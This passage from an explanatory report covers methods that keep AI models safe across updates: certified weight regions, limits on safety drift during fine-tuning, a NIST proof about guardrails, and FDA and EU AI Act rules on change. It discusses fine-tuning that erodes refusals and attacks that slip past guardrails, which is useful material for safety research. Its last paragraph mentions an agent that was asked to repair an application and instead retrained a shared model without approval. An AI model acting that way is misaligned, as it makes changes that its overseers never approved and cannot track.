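For 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. A developer who wants to promise 90 per cent accuracy based on 1,000 examples would therefore need the system to score at least 93.9 per cent on them. The promise covers only inputs like those in the test set, so it no longer holds if users start sending different ones.

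Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only small models. On handwritten digits, they certified a complete network with only two small convolutional layers and one ordinary layer. On photographs, they certified only the final part of an image model and kept the rest frozen. For language, they took the numerical summaries of text produced by large commercial models and certified a single layer on top, which classified hate speech or the sentiment of reviews. The language models themselves did not change. The result is closer to a guarantee for a small classifier attached to a language model, so it is a stretch for Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to describe it as a guarantee for real language-model systems.

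The certified minimum was useful in many of these tests but well below what the models achieved. In one series of image tests, the method was more accurate than its rivals, but its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy they reached without any guarantee. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for an earlier method that also certifies regions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time over ordinary training to finding the region, but by their measurements that took 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

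Room to learn also runs out, because each new task gets its own box and the weights have to stay where all the boxes overlap. If the first task allows a weight to lie between 1.7 and 2.3 and the second allows 1.5 to 1.9, later training can use only 1.7 to 1.9. A developer who keeps some old data can calculate a new box around the current weights, which amounts to a new approval but takes little work. Doing this improved results on the harder tests.

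### Whether limits on weights are enough

Most practical methods for protecting a language model's safety during fine-tuning limit its weights without certifying anything. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that such limits are insufficient unless the activations are limited too. Consider one layer with weights W and incoming activations h. If an update changes them by ΔW and Δh, the layer's total before its activation function changes by approximately

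W·Δh + ΔW·h

Limiting ΔW keeps the second term small but doesn't limit the first. If W stays at 4 and h rises from 1 to 1.5, the total rises from 4 to 6. Limiting only the activations also fails, because a developer can hold h steady only on the prompts it checks, and the changed weights may have a large effect on other prompts.

The argument is correct for a single layer, but it needs qualifying for a whole network. For the same input text, the activations entering a layer can change only if earlier weights change. Limits on every weight therefore limit the activations too, and a certified region accounts for this by following the ranges from layer to layer. Peng and colleagues' objection applies to methods that keep each layer's change small without bounding the total. If each of 30 layers could increase its output by 5 per cent, the final output could be more than four times as large.

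Their own method combines two limits. The first allows a layer's weights to change only in directions that harmful prompts hardly use. Suppose all harmful prompts reach a layer as multiples of (1, 0). A proposed weight change of (0.3, 0.5) then becomes (0, 0.5), which doesn't affect the layer's output for those prompts. But if training changes an earlier layer so that a harmful prompt arrives as (0.9, 0.4), the same weight change adds 0.2 to the output. The second limit is meant to prevent this. During training, the developer runs harmful prompts through the model and penalises changes in the internal features associated with refusing them. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, identifies these features beforehand.

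Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models separately on film-review sentiment, news topics and school mathematics. The table gives averages over the three tasks. Its figures for harmful answers are the share of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, both limits | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, both limits |
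| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 11% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 10% | 87% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 24% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 10% | 91% | 92% |

Each limit also helped on its own, and the two together gave the lowest rates. These are large improvements on models far bigger than any that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full, but they come without a guarantee. When half the training data was harmful, 31 per cent of Llama-2's answers were unsafe even with both limits. In another test, raising the learning rate increased the share of unsafe answers from 35 to 68 per cent. The prompts were also mostly explicit requests for harm, so the results provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

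Developers can also reduce the damage by using methods from research on catastrophic forgetting to preserve the model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods. The best one stored harmful prompts with the original model's numerical outputs for each, and penalised the new model for departing from those outputs. This method needs no access to internal features but, like Peng and colleagues' method, it is supported by tests rather than a proven limit on change.

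### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof about the limits of AI safeguards. The theorem is much narrower than NIST's description of it. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which supports a policy of continuous monitoring and updating. If the theorem did show this, it would be a strong reason to doubt any limit set in advance.

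The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The argument concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each prints at most one text, so there are infinitely many texts that none of them prints. Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could confirm, for some particular text, that no program of up to n bits prints it. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one the checker accepts for such a statement, and print the text that the proof is about. This program needs some fixed instructions plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 1,020 bits long, yet it prints a text that no program of up to a million bits can print, which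 is a contradiction. So for large enough n, the checker can never confirm such a statement, even though many such statements are true.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. For any checker, there is a true statement about a blocked prompt that the checker cannot prove. But the statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is the prompt. It concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The policy has also already blocked the prompts used in the proof.

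The further conclusion, that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy, therefore doesn't follow. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, since no prompt could get past it, though it would be useless. A stronger theorem would have to show that every guardrail that allows enough useful prompts also lets some harmful ones through, but this proof has no condition about usefulness. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length relies on the same statement about compression.

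The proof does not cover changes to a model's weights either. It is not evidence for or against a certified region, and it doesn't show that a guardrail that worked before an update will fail after it.

NIST's practical advice is sensible on other grounds, since attackers have repeatedly found ways around fixed safeguards. It recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. But if an organisation follows this advice by retraining a model or its filters, it has to check each repair for side effects, as it would any other update.

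### The FDA's change control plans

Product regulators have addressed changing software without waiting for proofs. In the United States, a company usually needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Frequent retraining would therefore require many submissions. The law now allows an exception under section 515C of the federal statute on food, drugs and devices, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). If the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

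FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to an earlier version of the guidance, the second part, called the modification protocol, covers how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The agency reviews the plan together with the device.

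*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that a plan should contain a limited number of changes, each with its own performance requirements. A plan cannot give open-ended permission to improve the product. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a company sells a program that finds lung nodules in scans. Its plan lets it retrain the program on images from a new type of scanner and send the new version straight to hospitals, provided that version finds at least 90 per cent of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that finds only 88 per cent cannot be released under the plan. If the company wants the program to look for heart disease as well, it needs a new submission however good the results are, because that changes what the device is for.

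An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps a user capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. Its maker had included a plan for later changes, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has since authorised such plans through all three of its main routes for bringing devices to market.

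The National Law Review points out that the guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make. In principle, a device could therefore keep learning in a hospital under an approved plan. It would still have to follow the approved protocol, which is much easier if it learns in batches and tests each update before using it. If its weights changed with every patient, there would be no time for such a test. A certified region could help most in this case, because a device can check in a fraction of a second that its weights are inside a box.

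Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest this use themselves. The FDA requires a company to settle in advance how it will judge each planned update, but the company can gather the evidence when it makes the change. The rule is therefore less strict than the paper's description, which says the company must demonstrate the updates' safety in advance. The process also avoids the problem identified by Bakman and colleagues' theorem, because the company tests the model it is about to release and does not rely on tests of its predecessor.

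### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to a wider range of products. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before placing these systems on the market, providers must put them through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, which providers can often carry out themselves.

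Under Article 43, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial under Article 43 if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

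An FDA plan needs the agency's approval, and its protocol has to say how the company will test each change. The European exception depends on what the provider wrote down beforehand, and an outside body might never examine that description if the provider is allowed to assess itself. A vague description of future learning could therefore cover many later changes, unless regulators or courts insist on precision.

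Article 15 deals with a danger specific to continued learning. A system's biased outputs can influence the data it later receives, and learning from that data can make the bias worse. For example, a hiring tool may learn only from the people it recommended, and so never receive data showing that it was wrong about the people it rejected. Providers have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives, at an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

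The Act's original start dates for these provisions were 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Performance limits and internal structure

Both sets of rules define permitted change mainly by a system's purpose and performance. Neither requires the parts inside a model to keep their roles. In the toy system, a developer could change s and adjust a and b to compensate, and the new version would pass any performance test. But an alarm on the internal value s·x would no longer mean the same thing, and the next training step would affect the two tasks differently than before.

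For many medical devices this is reasonable. A hospital cares whether the program finds nodules, and a rule that froze the model's internal organisation might block useful improvements for no benefit. The approach becomes a weakness when the case for safety depends on something inside the model, such as a probe that detects harmful requests or a removable region that holds dangerous knowledge. A retrained model could then meet every performance requirement even though the probe no longer works. Measuring behavioural drift after the update might not reveal the failure, because the behaviour may not have changed yet.

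A company could include such safeguards in the modification protocol of its FDA plan, which already has a place for retraining practices. There it could name the layers that may change, set limits on their weights, and require a new test of each probe before release. It could also specify a certified region, although for now that region could cover only a small model or the last layer of a large one. The company would have to freeze the rest of a large model or rely on testing after each update.

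These plans also depend on somebody knowing that a change is coming. An agent like the one in Irregular's experiment, which was asked to repair an application and chose to retrain the shared model, could make a change that no plan covers. If the model were part of a high-risk system in the EU and the retraining affected the system's compliance, it would be a substantial modification that the provider might not know about. A change control plan for such a system would therefore need a technical control that prevents the agent from deploying new weights outside the approved range.
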